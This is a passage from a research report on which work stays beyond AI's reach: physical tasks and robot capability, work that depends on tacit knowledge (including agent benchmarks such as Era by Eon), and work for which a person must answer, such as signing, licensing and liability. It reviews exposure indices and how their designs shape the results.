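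Such tests are expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first experiment, timing one person on a month of full-time work costs about $24,000, and a useful benchmark would need several people on each of dozens of tasks. This helps explain why METR has had to guess the human times for its longest tasks. The tests are also slow. An AI may write its plans in minutes, but it cannot shorten nine months of staff training. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models will have a horizon nearly six times as long by the time the training ends, and the result will describe a system that few people still use.

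## Physical work

A task is physical if its result requires acting on matter or being present. Dressing a wound is physical, but choosing the dressing from a photograph is not. Most of the tests described so far leave out physical work, so the evidence has to come from robots and vehicles.

The word covers four requirements, and machines are much further along with some than with others:

- Dexterity: handling objects, as in fitting a new valve to a boiler.
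- Mobility: getting to a place and moving around in it.
- Presence: being there for another person, or in case something goes wrong.
- Monitoring: watching the condition of a patient, a machine or a place.

Monitoring doesn't make a task physical if instruments already send the readings to a screen, since software can receive them too.

An acute care nurse's job includes all four requirements, but many of its tasks need only some or none of them. Documenting care needs none. Watching a ventilator's readings is monitoring, though someone must be close by in case the alarm sounds. Life support requires dexterity, mobility and presence together, and within seconds.

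For repair work, it helps to separate the diagnosis from the repair itself. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, split O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller units and had three AI models code each one's physical difficulty:

- D0: purely digital.
- D1: sensing or moving around, without touching particular objects.
- D2: handling objects in a workspace that engineers could fully control.
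- D3: handling objects in variable surroundings.
- D4: sensing, moving and handling together, where a five-second pause would cause failure.

Their example is diagnosing and repairing heating systems. They code the diagnosis as D0 and the repair as D3, although the diagnosis takes more thought. Coding them separately is useful because AI might do one and not the other. But the diagnosis is D0 only if the facts are already in digital form. If a technician has to take off a cover to see the burner, the diagnosis includes physical work too.

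Driving a train is physical work because it moves matter, but the train has its own motors and brakes, so a machine driver doesn't need hands. Some metro lines have run without drivers for decades, though they may still need human presence, such as someone to lead passengers out of a tunnel. The five levels don't suit driving well. A driver touches nothing outside the vehicle, which suggests D1, but a five-second pause at speed could be fatal, which suggests D4. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga themselves cite driverless taxis as progress on D3.

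### Physical demands in O*NET

O*NET records physical demands in three places. Of its 52 abilities, 31 are physical, psychomotor (control of movement) or sensory, from trunk strength to night vision. The work-context survey covers standing, climbing, kneeling and bending, as well as hazards such as heights. The work activities include handling and moving objects. These ratings describe whole occupations, so researchers have to judge from the task descriptions which of a nurse's tasks require physical work.

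Some indices make little use of these fields. Mouchel and colleagues gave their AI raters six work-context ratings, only one of which concerns physical effort. That rating combines repetitive physical activity with repetitive mental activity.

### Low scores by construction

Physical jobs score low on language-model rubrics because these count physical tasks as unexposed by definition. By this measure, language models could in theory affect 3.9% of work in grounds maintenance, 12.1% in transportation and 16.9% in construction (Euronews, 2026). Anthropic's report, the source of these figures, describes pruning trees as beyond AI's reach. Yet *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) puts tree trimmers among the 20 occupations most exposed to robots. The first result concerns language models and the second concerns robots, and neither comes from testing whether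 a machine can prune a tree.

Sartor and colleagues also show that failed answers explain little of the low scores. They multiplied two figures from the MIT survey of text answers: the share of a job family's tasks on which a language model might save time, and the share of answers that workers accepted. The product is 12% for construction and extraction and 52% for computing and mathematics. Almost all of the gap comes from the first figure, which an AI model estimated from task descriptions alone. Acceptance rates vary much less, from 49.8% to 69.0%.

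Even among measures of software, results depend on the choice of technology. Lee and colleagues note that the trial-and-error index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* finds high exposure for railway conductors and gas plant operators, whom language-model measures miss. The index's check for physical tasks also changes the results substantially. In total, 10,011 tasks in 847 occupations pass the check. When only those tasks count, 150 occupations combine low language-model exposure with high suitability for trial-and-error learning, but only 17 of those 150 do so when all tasks count.

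### Three ways to rate robots

Webb's patent-based robot score mostly reflects older machines programmed for repetitive factory work. Sartor and colleagues instead listed 16 capabilities from 78 documents on robotics, such as grasping and moving over terrain. An AI model scored how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. An occupation's exposure is then

exposure = Σ (R × I × L) / Σ (I × L)

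where R is an ability's total score across the 16 capabilities, and I and L are its importance and required level in the occupation. The result ranks the 22 job families almost exactly opposite to Felten, Raj and Seamans's ability-based AI score (a rank correlation of −0.93).

Some of the weights are odd. Mathematical reasoning (3.98) counts for more than the strength to lift and carry (3.51). Spatial orientation has the largest weight (11.75), which may be why airline pilots are in the top 20. The bigger limitation is that Sartor and colleagues told the AI model to assume that the robot already had each capability, which is why they call their index an upper bound.

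Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) starts from robots that exist today, and the ranking changes. In this table, the two scores are in standard deviations from the average occupation:

| Job family | Ability-based AI score | Sartor and colleagues' robot score | Anthropic on today's robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation and material moving | −0.73 | 1.01 | Driving and warehouse jobs highly exposed |
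| Installation and repair | −0.84 | 0.92 | General repair not exposed |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 | Nursing not exposed |

The two robot measures differ most on repair. Repair requires grasping, tool use and movement, so it scores high if robots have those capabilities. But today's robots can do little repair work, even in highly controlled surroundings. Potential also varies by type of robot, and *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* finds that robots that work alongside people have potential in hospitality and agriculture that other robots lack.

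### Dull, dirty and dangerous jobs

People often justify automation as relief from unpleasant work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, by Siyi Yu, tests whether AI exposure is higher in occupations with worse working conditions. Yu combined 21 work-context items into a condition score for 754 US occupations, which cover 92% of employment. Eight items concern danger (such as hazardous equipment), eight concern dirt and discomfort (such as noise and contaminants), and five concern dullness (such as repetitive motions and lack of freedom to make decisions).

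Occupations with worse working conditions tend to be less exposed to AI. Within the same broad job group, an occupation one standard deviation higher in language-model exposure scores 0.35 standard deviations lower on bad working conditions, on average. When exposure is measured by the ability-based AI score instead, the difference is 0.53 standard deviations.

Most of this association seems to arise because dirty and dangerous jobs are physical. When Yu adjusted for standing, climbing, kneeling and bending in the 736 occupations with complete data, the coefficient for language-model exposure shrank from −0.34 to −0.09. After further adjustment for preparation and wages, its confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 0.02, so there may be no association left. For the ability-based score, the adjusted coefficient was −0.19 and the interval stayed below zero. Whether an association remains therefore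 depends on the exposure measure. Both exposure measures use O*NET data, as do the condition scores.

The dullness score also mixes low worker discretion with repetition and machine pacing. Language-model exposure is clearly lower where workers have little discretion (−0.33), but its link with repetition and machine pacing is weak (−0.10, with an interval that includes zero).

Yu counts 286 occupations whose conditions are worse than the median and whose exposure is at or below the median on both measures. They account for 41 million jobs, including construction labourers, nursing assistants and heavy truck drivers. Truck drivers are also among the 20 occupations most exposed to robots in Sartor and colleagues' index, so a job with low exposure to language models can still be highly exposed to robots.

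### What robots can do

Driverless vehicles are the clearest success. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Waymo provides more than 450,000 paid rides a week in over 15 cities. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain report that mines use thousands of driverless haulage trucks. These services still operate only in set areas, and people monitor some of them.

Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks in February 2026:

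| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial production | Picking varied warehouse items, underwater inspection |
| Pilot service | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits in the lab | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
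| Only fragments shown | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Roboticists said in interviews that warehouse picking succeeds more than 99% of the time. For laundry, companies report success rates that vary by item. DYNA Robotics says its machines folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% met quality standards. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though this matters less if they can work through the night.

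Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects and places, and research papers support this. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, one robot control model succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those it trained on and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. *WLA³* (2026) reports a better result on a real robot, which averaged 81.9% success on six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. But the robot had trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, so only the conditions were new. At that success rate, it would still need rescuing about once in every six attempts.

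*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) shows how uneven the skills are. It tested robot control programs in simulated layouts held back for the purpose, before and after a round of improvements:

| Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
| Plug in a charger | 11% | 23% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
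| Pack objects into a box | 2% | 7% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

Simulations are popular because real trials are slow and there are many combinations of conditions to test. Five camera positions, five table heights, five wordings of the instruction and five starting positions make 625 combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proposes testing only the most informative ones. It still calls tests on real hardware the gold standard, because simulators get some of the physics and appearance wrong.

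### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described the paradox that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. Sorting recycling by hand takes little thought but is hard for a robot, while drafting a legal brief takes expertise but no physical work.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) builds on the idea that evolution had far longer to perfect movement and perception than mathematics, so nearly everyone moves well, while people differ greatly at mathematics. Schaal had an AI model rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks on how much people's performance varies and on three other factors, including how much training data exists. Maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked as the hardest to automate. Sartor and colleagues' index ranks farming and construction among the easiest. The two indexes can disagree this much because neither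 tests a robot.

The evolutionary explanation only partly fits the evidence on robots. Finding a way through a space is an ancient animal skill and using a key is a recent human one, yet robots are good at the first and bad at the second. (A defender could reply that gripping is also ancient, and that using a key is only a new application of it.) Rivière and Denain offer a simpler explanation, that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. This also explains why robots were used in warehouses, where engineers can arrange everything around them, before they were used in kitchens.

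The gains in stacking bowls and fastening screws suggest that the paradox isn't a fixed limit either. Language models are also starting to help. Anthropic found that when the strongest ones supervised a robot's control model, they improved results on tasks the control model couldn't do alone, but made results somewhat worse on tasks it could. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude models operating a robot dog still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

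### How much is out of reach

Anthropic's robot index gives a rough estimate of how much physical work robots cannot yet do. According to a Korean news report on the index (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*), physical tasks fill 46% of US working hours, and robots can do 74% of them, or 34% of all hours. That leaves about 12% of all hours, a quarter of physical work, that today's robots cannot do even in favourable settings. This is the physical work most likely to be out of reach, though the estimate rests on an assessment of existing robots, not on failed trials of each task.

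The 34% calls for more caution because it includes tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, or in orderly places, such as warehouses, as well as tasks they can do in unpredictable places, such as roads. Anthropic says most of the 34% is in limited settings. A robot that can stack boxes in a purpose-built warehouse may not be able to clear a shop's cluttered storeroom. Robots have therefore not been shown to succeed at most physical work under ordinary conditions, and much of that work is untested. For example, none of Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks is a construction job.

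Cost keeps people in many jobs that robots could do. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if prices fall as they have in the past. Robots can weld, but 최 reports that automating the surrounding work too, such as moving large parts and climbing ladders, would cost about five times as much as human labour. These cost estimates are uncertain. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put the humanoid robot Digit at $10 to $12 an hour, which would undercut many warehouse wages, and report a 98% task success rate at Amazon.

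By Anthropic's estimate, the amount of physical work beyond robots has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that rate, halving the 12% would take 34 years. However, the rate is a historical average, based mostly on years before robots learned from large amounts of data.

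## Work that depends on tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work without putting it into words. For example, a mechanic can hear that a bearing is about to fail, and an editor can know that a paragraph is in the wrong place before finding the reason. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". According to the reference publisher EBSCO, his example was that people can spot a loved one's face in a crowd without being able to explain how.

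The term now covers three things that pose different problems for AI:

- Inexpressible skill: an ability that its owner can't describe, such as recognising a face or balancing on a bicycle.
- Unwritten knowledge: facts that somebody could state but nobody has recorded.
- Local knowledge: familiarity with the people and practices of one organisation, such as which of two conflicting sales systems the finance department trusts.

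Local knowledge often consists of unwritten facts, but it can also be a skill, such as knowing how to give a particular director bad news. In a 1945 essay, available on Econlib, the economist Friedrich Hayek called it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He thought it gave practically everyone some advantage over everyone else.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by why it stays tacit. Some knowledge is unwritten only because people keep secrets or don't realize that someone else needs to be told, as he explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. He thinks bodily skills could in principle be explained too, but he foresees no way to make explicit the judgment that depends on belonging to a society. In his example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking but can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the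 ideal and still be acceptable.

### From rules to examples

David Autor, who had co-written the 2003 paper on routine tasks, later used Polanyi's observation to explain which work computers had left to people. The argument of his *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) runs roughly as follows:

1. To automate a task, a programmer has to write down the rules for doing it.
2. For some tasks, nobody can state the rules that people follow.
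3. Those tasks therefore resist automation.

This fits the history of ordinary software well. Computers took over payroll decades before they could recognise faces, though almost anyone finds faces easier.

Machine learning removes the first premise, because no one has to know the rules. To build a system that recognises faces, engineers collect photographs labelled with names, and the software adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Autor discussed this possibility in the same paper. The customer support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied is a later case, since it passed on some of the best workers' practices to newcomers.

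A weaker version of the argument still holds. AI needs stated rules, examples to learn from, or a score to practise against, and some tasks have none of these. A useful example records what the worker noticed, what they did and how it turned out. A photograph labelled with what it shows has everything the software needs. But when a site manager keeps two electricians apart because they quarrel, the only record is a rota that doesn't give the reason.

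On this version, whether anyone has recorded the work matters more than whether workers can explain it. Recognising a face is deeply tacit, but AI can do it. The manager could explain the rota in one sentence, but AI has no way to learn it until somebody asks.

Having examples doesn't guarantee success either, as Fable 5.1's cluttered graph for Epoch AI showed.

### Schaal's index

Schaal's index of O*NET tasks includes a measure of tacit knowledge. Three AI models scored the tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors, where 2 always means easier to automate:

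- Performance variance: how much trained workers differ at the task.
- Data abundance: how many digital examples of it exist.
- Tacit knowledge: how little of it the task needs.
- Algorithmic gap: how small the human brain's natural advantage is.

A task's overall score is the average of the four, and core tasks count double in an occupation's score. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers are among the most exposed occupations, while riggers, power-line installers and rock splitters are among the least exposed.

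These extremes reveal little about tacit knowledge, because the other three factors can outweigh it in the average. A design task that needs a great deal of tacit knowledge (0) but scores 2 on the other factors averages 1.5, which is high. A lifting task that needs hardly any (2) but scores 0 on the others averages 0.5. In Schaal's results, the tacit-knowledge score does tend to fall as the others rise.

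Better-paid occupations need more tacit knowledge, according to the index. Schaal connects this with evidence that AI has hurt junior workers most, including a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Senior workers may be less affected because they have tacit knowledge that AI can't yet learn.

But the scoring instructions weaken this finding because they partly build the link with wages into the definition of tacit knowledge. A task's score depends on whether entry-level workers usually do it or whether it takes extensive education and seniority. Education and seniority tend to raise pay even when the knowledge comes from a textbook. A tax lawyer's knowledge of published rules could therefore count as tacit, while a knack that every farm worker picks up in one season might not.

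### What a rater can see in one sentence

Schaal's raters were three AI models that saw only an occupation's title and a task statement, and no human raters checked their scores. The models disagreed less about tacit knowledge than about any other factor, but they may only have agreed on which jobs sound senior. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated jobs with "technician" in the title as much more exposed than the other two did.

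The sample answers in the instructions show how much a rater has to add to the task statement. One task is to inspect event facilities to make sure they meet customers' requirements. Schaal scores it 0, the score for the most tacit knowledge, because customers leave requirements unsaid and venues have hidden faults. These are good reasons, but they come from knowing about events, and the task statement mentions neither.

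Another sample task, typing data from paper forms into spreadsheets, gets a 2. But an experienced clerk may know things that a rater who has never done the job has no reason to think of, for example that one supplier writes the month before the day, or that one doctor's sevens look like ones.

Some task statements reveal a skill, for example by mentioning that a worker adjusts a machine "by feel". Local knowledge can't appear, because each statement has to fit an occupation across the whole country. O*NET's ratings of "knowledge" don't help, since they cover organised principles and facts in general domains, as Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) note in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*. Interviews with workers can recover some of what is missing.

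### Tests that supply the context

Most tests of AI also leave out tacit knowledge, because their designers provide every fact the task needs. This makes grading fair and keeps the test cheap. If only a colleague knew a necessary fact, the designers would have to supply someone for the AI to ask.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personnel officer who has to work out the official start dates of a group of employees after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of these sources conflict.

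Barres and colleagues found that, of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, two involved tacit knowledge and four involved knowledge held by coworkers. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index involved neither. An AI model classified the benchmarks from their papers, so it may have missed features that the papers don't describe, but a few more cases would still leave both counts low. Two of the researchers work at Mercor, which builds such benchmarks.

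Some researchers have varied the context they give AI models. The models tested in GDPval did worse with less context. *DRBench* (2025) scatters the relevant facts across emails, chats, files and the web. The most informative results come from *Era by Eon* (2026). Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues at the company Eon generated a fictional firm with 250 customers and gave AI agents access to its sales, support and document systems.

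In one set of questions, the agent can find every rule it needs in the question or a company document, while in the other, the answer depends on a fact that is in neither. One question in the second set asks what discount a customer is owed for poor service. The contract record shows 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent support request, up to 15. The agent has to find the promise and count the months to reach the right answer, 15%.

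These are the results for the four strongest models on the stated-rule questions, using the same program:

| Model | Rules stated | Fact hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 of 27 | 15 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 27 | 6 of 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 of 27 | 12 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 27 | 2 of 24 |

The models' results look close when the rules are stated but far apart when a fact is hidden. A test that supplies all the context would not show this difference. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison isn't controlled, and the second column covers only eight questions with three attempts each.

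Performance depended heavily on the kind of fact that was hidden. One question required agents to work out a forecasting method from an old report that showed results but no rules. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got this right in all 12 of their attempts, across two agent programs. Autor's original argument would rule out this kind of task, but the models did it from one worked example.

Two other questions required agents to choose between similar records, such as three renewal offers, only one of which was still valid on the day the customer signed. Together, the agents succeeded once in 72 attempts. The best two models searched less on these questions than on the others and never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think these models may have stopped once they found a plausible record.

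Nobody measured how well people would do on these tasks, so the failures don't show that an employee would beat the AI. The firm is also artificial, and the salesperson makes the promise at the end of a call without anything earlier leading up to it. Epoch AI's tests on its own work come closer to a real organisation, but they compare models without testing how different amounts of background information affect the results.

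### A salesperson, a technician and an editor

Some of a senior salesperson's knowledge is already in the company's records. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), which argues for a system to capture such knowledge, places it in chat threads, voice notes, recorded calls and the differences between the sales database and what really happened. In Eon's fictional firm, for example, a salesperson recorded a lost deal under "timing", although the customer said on a call that an outage was to blame. If real salespeople do this often, an AI that learns from the database will learn the wrong reasons for losing deals. Salespeople may also keep what they know about a client to themselves, because that knowledge makes them harder to replace.

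The skills a maintenance technician uses but nobody can describe may be easier to automate than the work that depends on unrecorded facts. Schaal's instructions give adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound as an example of a task with hardly any digital record. Microphones and vibration sensors could create one, and AI could then learn what a failing bearing sounds like without anybody describing the sound. But it would need recordings that end in a failure, and a well-run plant has few of those. The technician may also know that one pump has had a non-standard seal since its last repair. That is easy to describe, but if nobody wrote it down, the AI will order the wrong part.

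Published text is plentiful, and tracked changes show what an editor did to a draft. The hardest part of editing seems to be deciding whether an odd sentence is a fault or the author's style, and when a text is good enough to print. This resembles the baker's judgment of the loaf, which Collins thinks nobody can make explicit. But a language model doesn't need that judgment made explicit, because it learns from a vast number of texts that editors have already accepted. To test whether it has learned enough, experienced editors could choose blind between an AI's edit and a colleague's edit of the same manuscript. Even a model whose edits they preferred might not be able to predict which authors would withdraw an article over a minor change.

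In all three jobs, the work called "tacit" includes parts that AI could learn from existing records, parts that need new recordings and parts that somebody only has to mention, so the label doesn't settle whether the work remains beyond AI.

### Turning tacit knowledge into data

Much of this knowledge may therefore stop being an obstacle as AI systems gain access to company records and remember earlier work. *Hivemind* (2026) reports that AI is already very good at combining written knowledge from different sources, and that memory tools capture some of the reasoning that surfaces while people work with AI. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes writing down an organisation's knowledge as "skills", short units of instruction that agents can use directly. Gruenbaum and colleagues believe their agents lacked only a handful of facts of the kind a new employee learns in the first few weeks.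 They suggest giving agents a written store of such facts, but have not yet tested one.

AI can also gather unwritten knowledge by asking people for it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent questioned the employees of simulated companies to reconstruct descriptions of database tables. It achieved a recall of 94.9%, often without reaching the employee who was the original source. This is encouraging for unwritten knowledge, but it doesn't apply to skills people can't put into words, because an employee could state every missing piece. Real employees may also be busy, forgetful or unwilling to help.

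The reply is strongest for facts that someone can state and has no reason to hide, and weaker when the difficulty is noticing that a fact is missing. Eon's agents had access to all the evidence they needed to choose the right renewal offer but almost always chose the wrong one. More records would not obviously have helped, and might have added other plausible wrong answers.

A company could test whether an AI can handle work that depends on tacit knowledge by giving it access to the same files, mailbox and colleagues as a new employee. If the task were a sales forecast, the AI could ask which sales system the finance team trusts, as a new employee would have to, but it would fail if a colleague had to correct the forecast afterwards.

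## Work for which a person must answer

Even if an AI system got that sales forecast right, the company might still want a named manager to present it to the board and take the consequences if sales fell short. The requirement that a person answer for the result, which makes work accountable, can come from four sources:

- Legal duty: a law or licence reserves an act for a person, such as signing an audit report.
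- Liability for harm: somebody has to pay, or face punishment, if the work injures people or loses their money.
- The client's wish: a customer wants a person, even if a machine would do the work equally well.
- The organisation's need: an employer wants someone it can blame when things go wrong and promote when they go well.

Several of these reasons often apply at once. The law may require a teaching licence, parents may want a human teacher, and the school needs someone to be responsible for the class. Repealing the licence rule would leave the other two reasons in place.

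### "AI cannot" and "AI may not"

A test can show whether AI can do a task, but laws, contracts and preferences determine whether it may do the task alone. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) puts work where law or the consequences of errors require human responsibility in a separate category from work that AI does not yet do well enough. Either reason could explain a low adoption rate, like the one for preparing medical documents.

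The distinction between work AI cannot do and work a person must answer for affects what belongs on a list of remaining tasks. If AI prepares a correct tax return and an accountant signs it unchanged, only the signing still needs a person. O*NET treats preparing a return as one task. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) splits it into parts such as gathering documents, computing taxable income and authorising the return for submission. The paper does the same for all of O*NET, producing 99,157 subtasks. Three AI models then judged twice whether AI could complete each subtask, first on technical ability alone and then with economic, regulatory and organisational constraints. But the final score uses the more conservative answer, so it doesn't separate subtasks AI cannot do from those that only the constraints prevent it from doing. Reporting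 both answers would show which work AI could take on if the rules changed.

The same problem affects the index in *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026). Two AI models rated how much of each O*NET task a person could hand over to an AI agent. Their instructions were to ignore what the law allows and to record separately whether law, licence or liability requires a person. Yet the paper says that a radiology report can't reach the top level because a licensed radiologist must read the images and sign. Only 2.4% of tasks reached that level, and the rest may include some that AI could complete but a person must sign.

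The models flagged an accountability barrier on 44.8% of professionals' work, weighted by importance and frequency, but on only 10.8% of clerical work. Even among professionals, lack of access to systems, data or places was a more common barrier, at 64.2%.

### A surgeon, an auditor, a judge and a notary

Surgery is hard to automate mainly because an operation needs precise handling in variable surroundings, where robots are weakest. Hospitals would still need surgeons even without the licensing law. But AI might advise well on whether to operate, using scans and records, and for that decision the hospital's liability and the patient's wish for a human doctor could limit automation more than AI's ability does.

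An auditor's signature is a clearer case of legal duty. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, when a firm audits a company, a named individual must sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. This role does not expose the individual to any extra civil liability under the Act, so the person who must sign may not be the one who must pay. The signature rule also does not limit how much of the checking can be done by software beforehand.

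A judge's ruling is binding because of the judge's office. If an AI wrote the same ruling, it would bind nobody. More accurate AI would not change this, but a legislature could, for example by letting software decide small claims.

A notary confirms who is signing a document and that they are signing willingly. Software can compare a face with a passport photograph, but it may not detect that a relative is pressuring an elderly signer. Since 2012, Virginia has let notaries do this work over video instead of in the same room, but it still requires a notary. Video calls had been common for years by then, so the change did not depend on any new technical ability.

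Rules can also persist after the technology improves. According to *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI (Richmond, 2026), court reporters have some of the highest AI exposure scores, but in most jurisdictions a person must still certify each transcript.

### Responsibility in O*NET and the IMF's index

No O*NET work-context item records who must sign or who would answer for a mistake. The closest items cover the consequences of error, the impact of decisions, and responsibility for results and for safety. Taken literally, the safety item's current name, "Health and Safety of Other Workers", covers a surgeon's colleagues but not the patient. The error item measures how bad a mistake would be, not who would answer for it.

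The International Monetary Fund's complementarity index relies on these items. It comes from Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, who wanted to separate exposed occupations that AI is likely to support from those it may replace. They chose 11 work-context items and added O*NET's "job zone", a five-step scale of education and training. These form six components:

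| Component | O*NET items |
|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact, public speaking |
| Responsibility | For outcomes, for others' health |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people |
| Criticality | Consequences of error, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions |
| Routine | Degree of automation (reversed), unstructured work |
| Skills | Job zone |

The complementarity score θ is the plain average of the six, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then reduces an occupation's exposure:

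adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

The adjustment leaves exposure unchanged for hand cutters and trimmers, who have the lowest complementarity (θ = 0.31), and reduces it by 47% for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, who have the highest (θ = 0.78). Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure before the adjustment, but telemarketers have very low complementarity, so they count as much easier to replace in the index.

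Responsibility and criticality together make up only a third of θ. The consequences of error are one of three items in one of six components, so their weight is one eighteenth. Raising an occupation's error rating from the minimum to the maximum would therefore raise θ by less than 0.06. Training has three times that weight. An occupation may score high because it requires long study and many meetings, even if its workers have little to answer for.

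Pizzinelli and colleagues attribute the surgeons' high score to the wide adoption of AI in healthcare, but the index contains no data on adoption. They acknowledge that they chose its items by their own judgment of what societies will want, and that the index may become less useful as people come to trust AI with responsible work.

Gao and Huang (2026) give risk much more weight in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*. Four small AI models scored each of O*NET's detailed work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm a failure could cause. A risk of serious litigation caps an activity's automation score at 0.3, and a risk of injury or death sets it to zero. The conclusion in the paper's title therefore follows partly from these caps, which are assumptions. A driving error can kill, so driving a taxi should score zero on this scale, although driverless taxis already carry paying passengers.

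For the 34 activities on which the AI models disagreed most, the models' average risk rating was 2.51 out of 5, compared with 2.86 from human experts in law, ethics and management and 2.69 from technology experts. AI raters may therefore underestimate how cautious organisations will be in unclear cases.

### OpenAI's jobs framework

OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework, published in April 2026, sorts 921 US occupations with about 148 million jobs. It starts with the 2023 exposure ratings, then asks whether the work still needs a person and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to keep people employed. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives examples for each of the four categories:

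| Category | Share of jobs | Typical reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, weak need for a person, too little new demand | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Will reorganise | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little new demand | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| May grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough new demand | Tutors, financial advisers |
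| Less immediate change | 46% | Mostly low exposure | Electricians, roofers |

OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 decided whether an occupation needs a person by applying a set of rules to the occupation's title and description. The need can be physical, regulatory (a licensed person must approve, or someone must take responsibility) or relational (the service depends on trust, care or teaching). If more than one applies, physical need takes priority, followed by regulatory need. Richmond says that AI may already be able to do almost everything a remote customer service representative does, but that many customers would rather talk to a person. The framework doesn't count this kind of general preference for human contact as a need.

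Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (2026) puts 49% of 2,609 European occupation titles in the physical group and 28% in the regulatory group. The framework assigns groups in order of priority, so the regulatory group leaves out a lot of accountable work. General-care nurses, for example, are in the physical group, though they are also licensed and responsible for patients' safety. The 28% is therefore a minimum for the share of occupations that count as accountable under the framework. It is also a share of titles, so a legal guardian counts as much as a far more common occupation.

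Richmond treats ChatGPT records as support for the framework because use is highest in the jobs at higher automation risk. In those jobs, tasks that AI could affect and that people bring to ChatGPT take up 23.8% of working time, compared with 14.9% in jobs that will reorganise. But the first group also has more work that AI could affect, at 90.0% of working time compared with 67.1%. The share of this work that people bring to ChatGPT is similar, at 26% in the first group and 22% in the second. The need for a person seems to make little difference to whether people use AI, which makes sense if lawyers let it draft documents that they then sign.

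The classification covers whole occupations, so a single act reserved for a person can make a job count as needing one. Richmond notes that lawyers could remain necessary while their numbers fall, if each handles much more work and lower prices bring in few new clients.

### What workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers how far people should stay involved. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated 844 computer-based O*NET tasks that they knew. Another 52 people with experience in AI agents rated what was feasible. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale:

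- H1: AI does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: AI needs minimal human input.
- H3: AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either alone.
- H4: AI needs human input to succeed.
- H5: AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more involvement than experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. Experts gave mostly H1 ratings to five of the ten occupations with the largest disagreements. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Only editors mostly chose H5.

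For 46.1% of tasks, workers' average rating favoured letting AI take over completely, usually to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1%.

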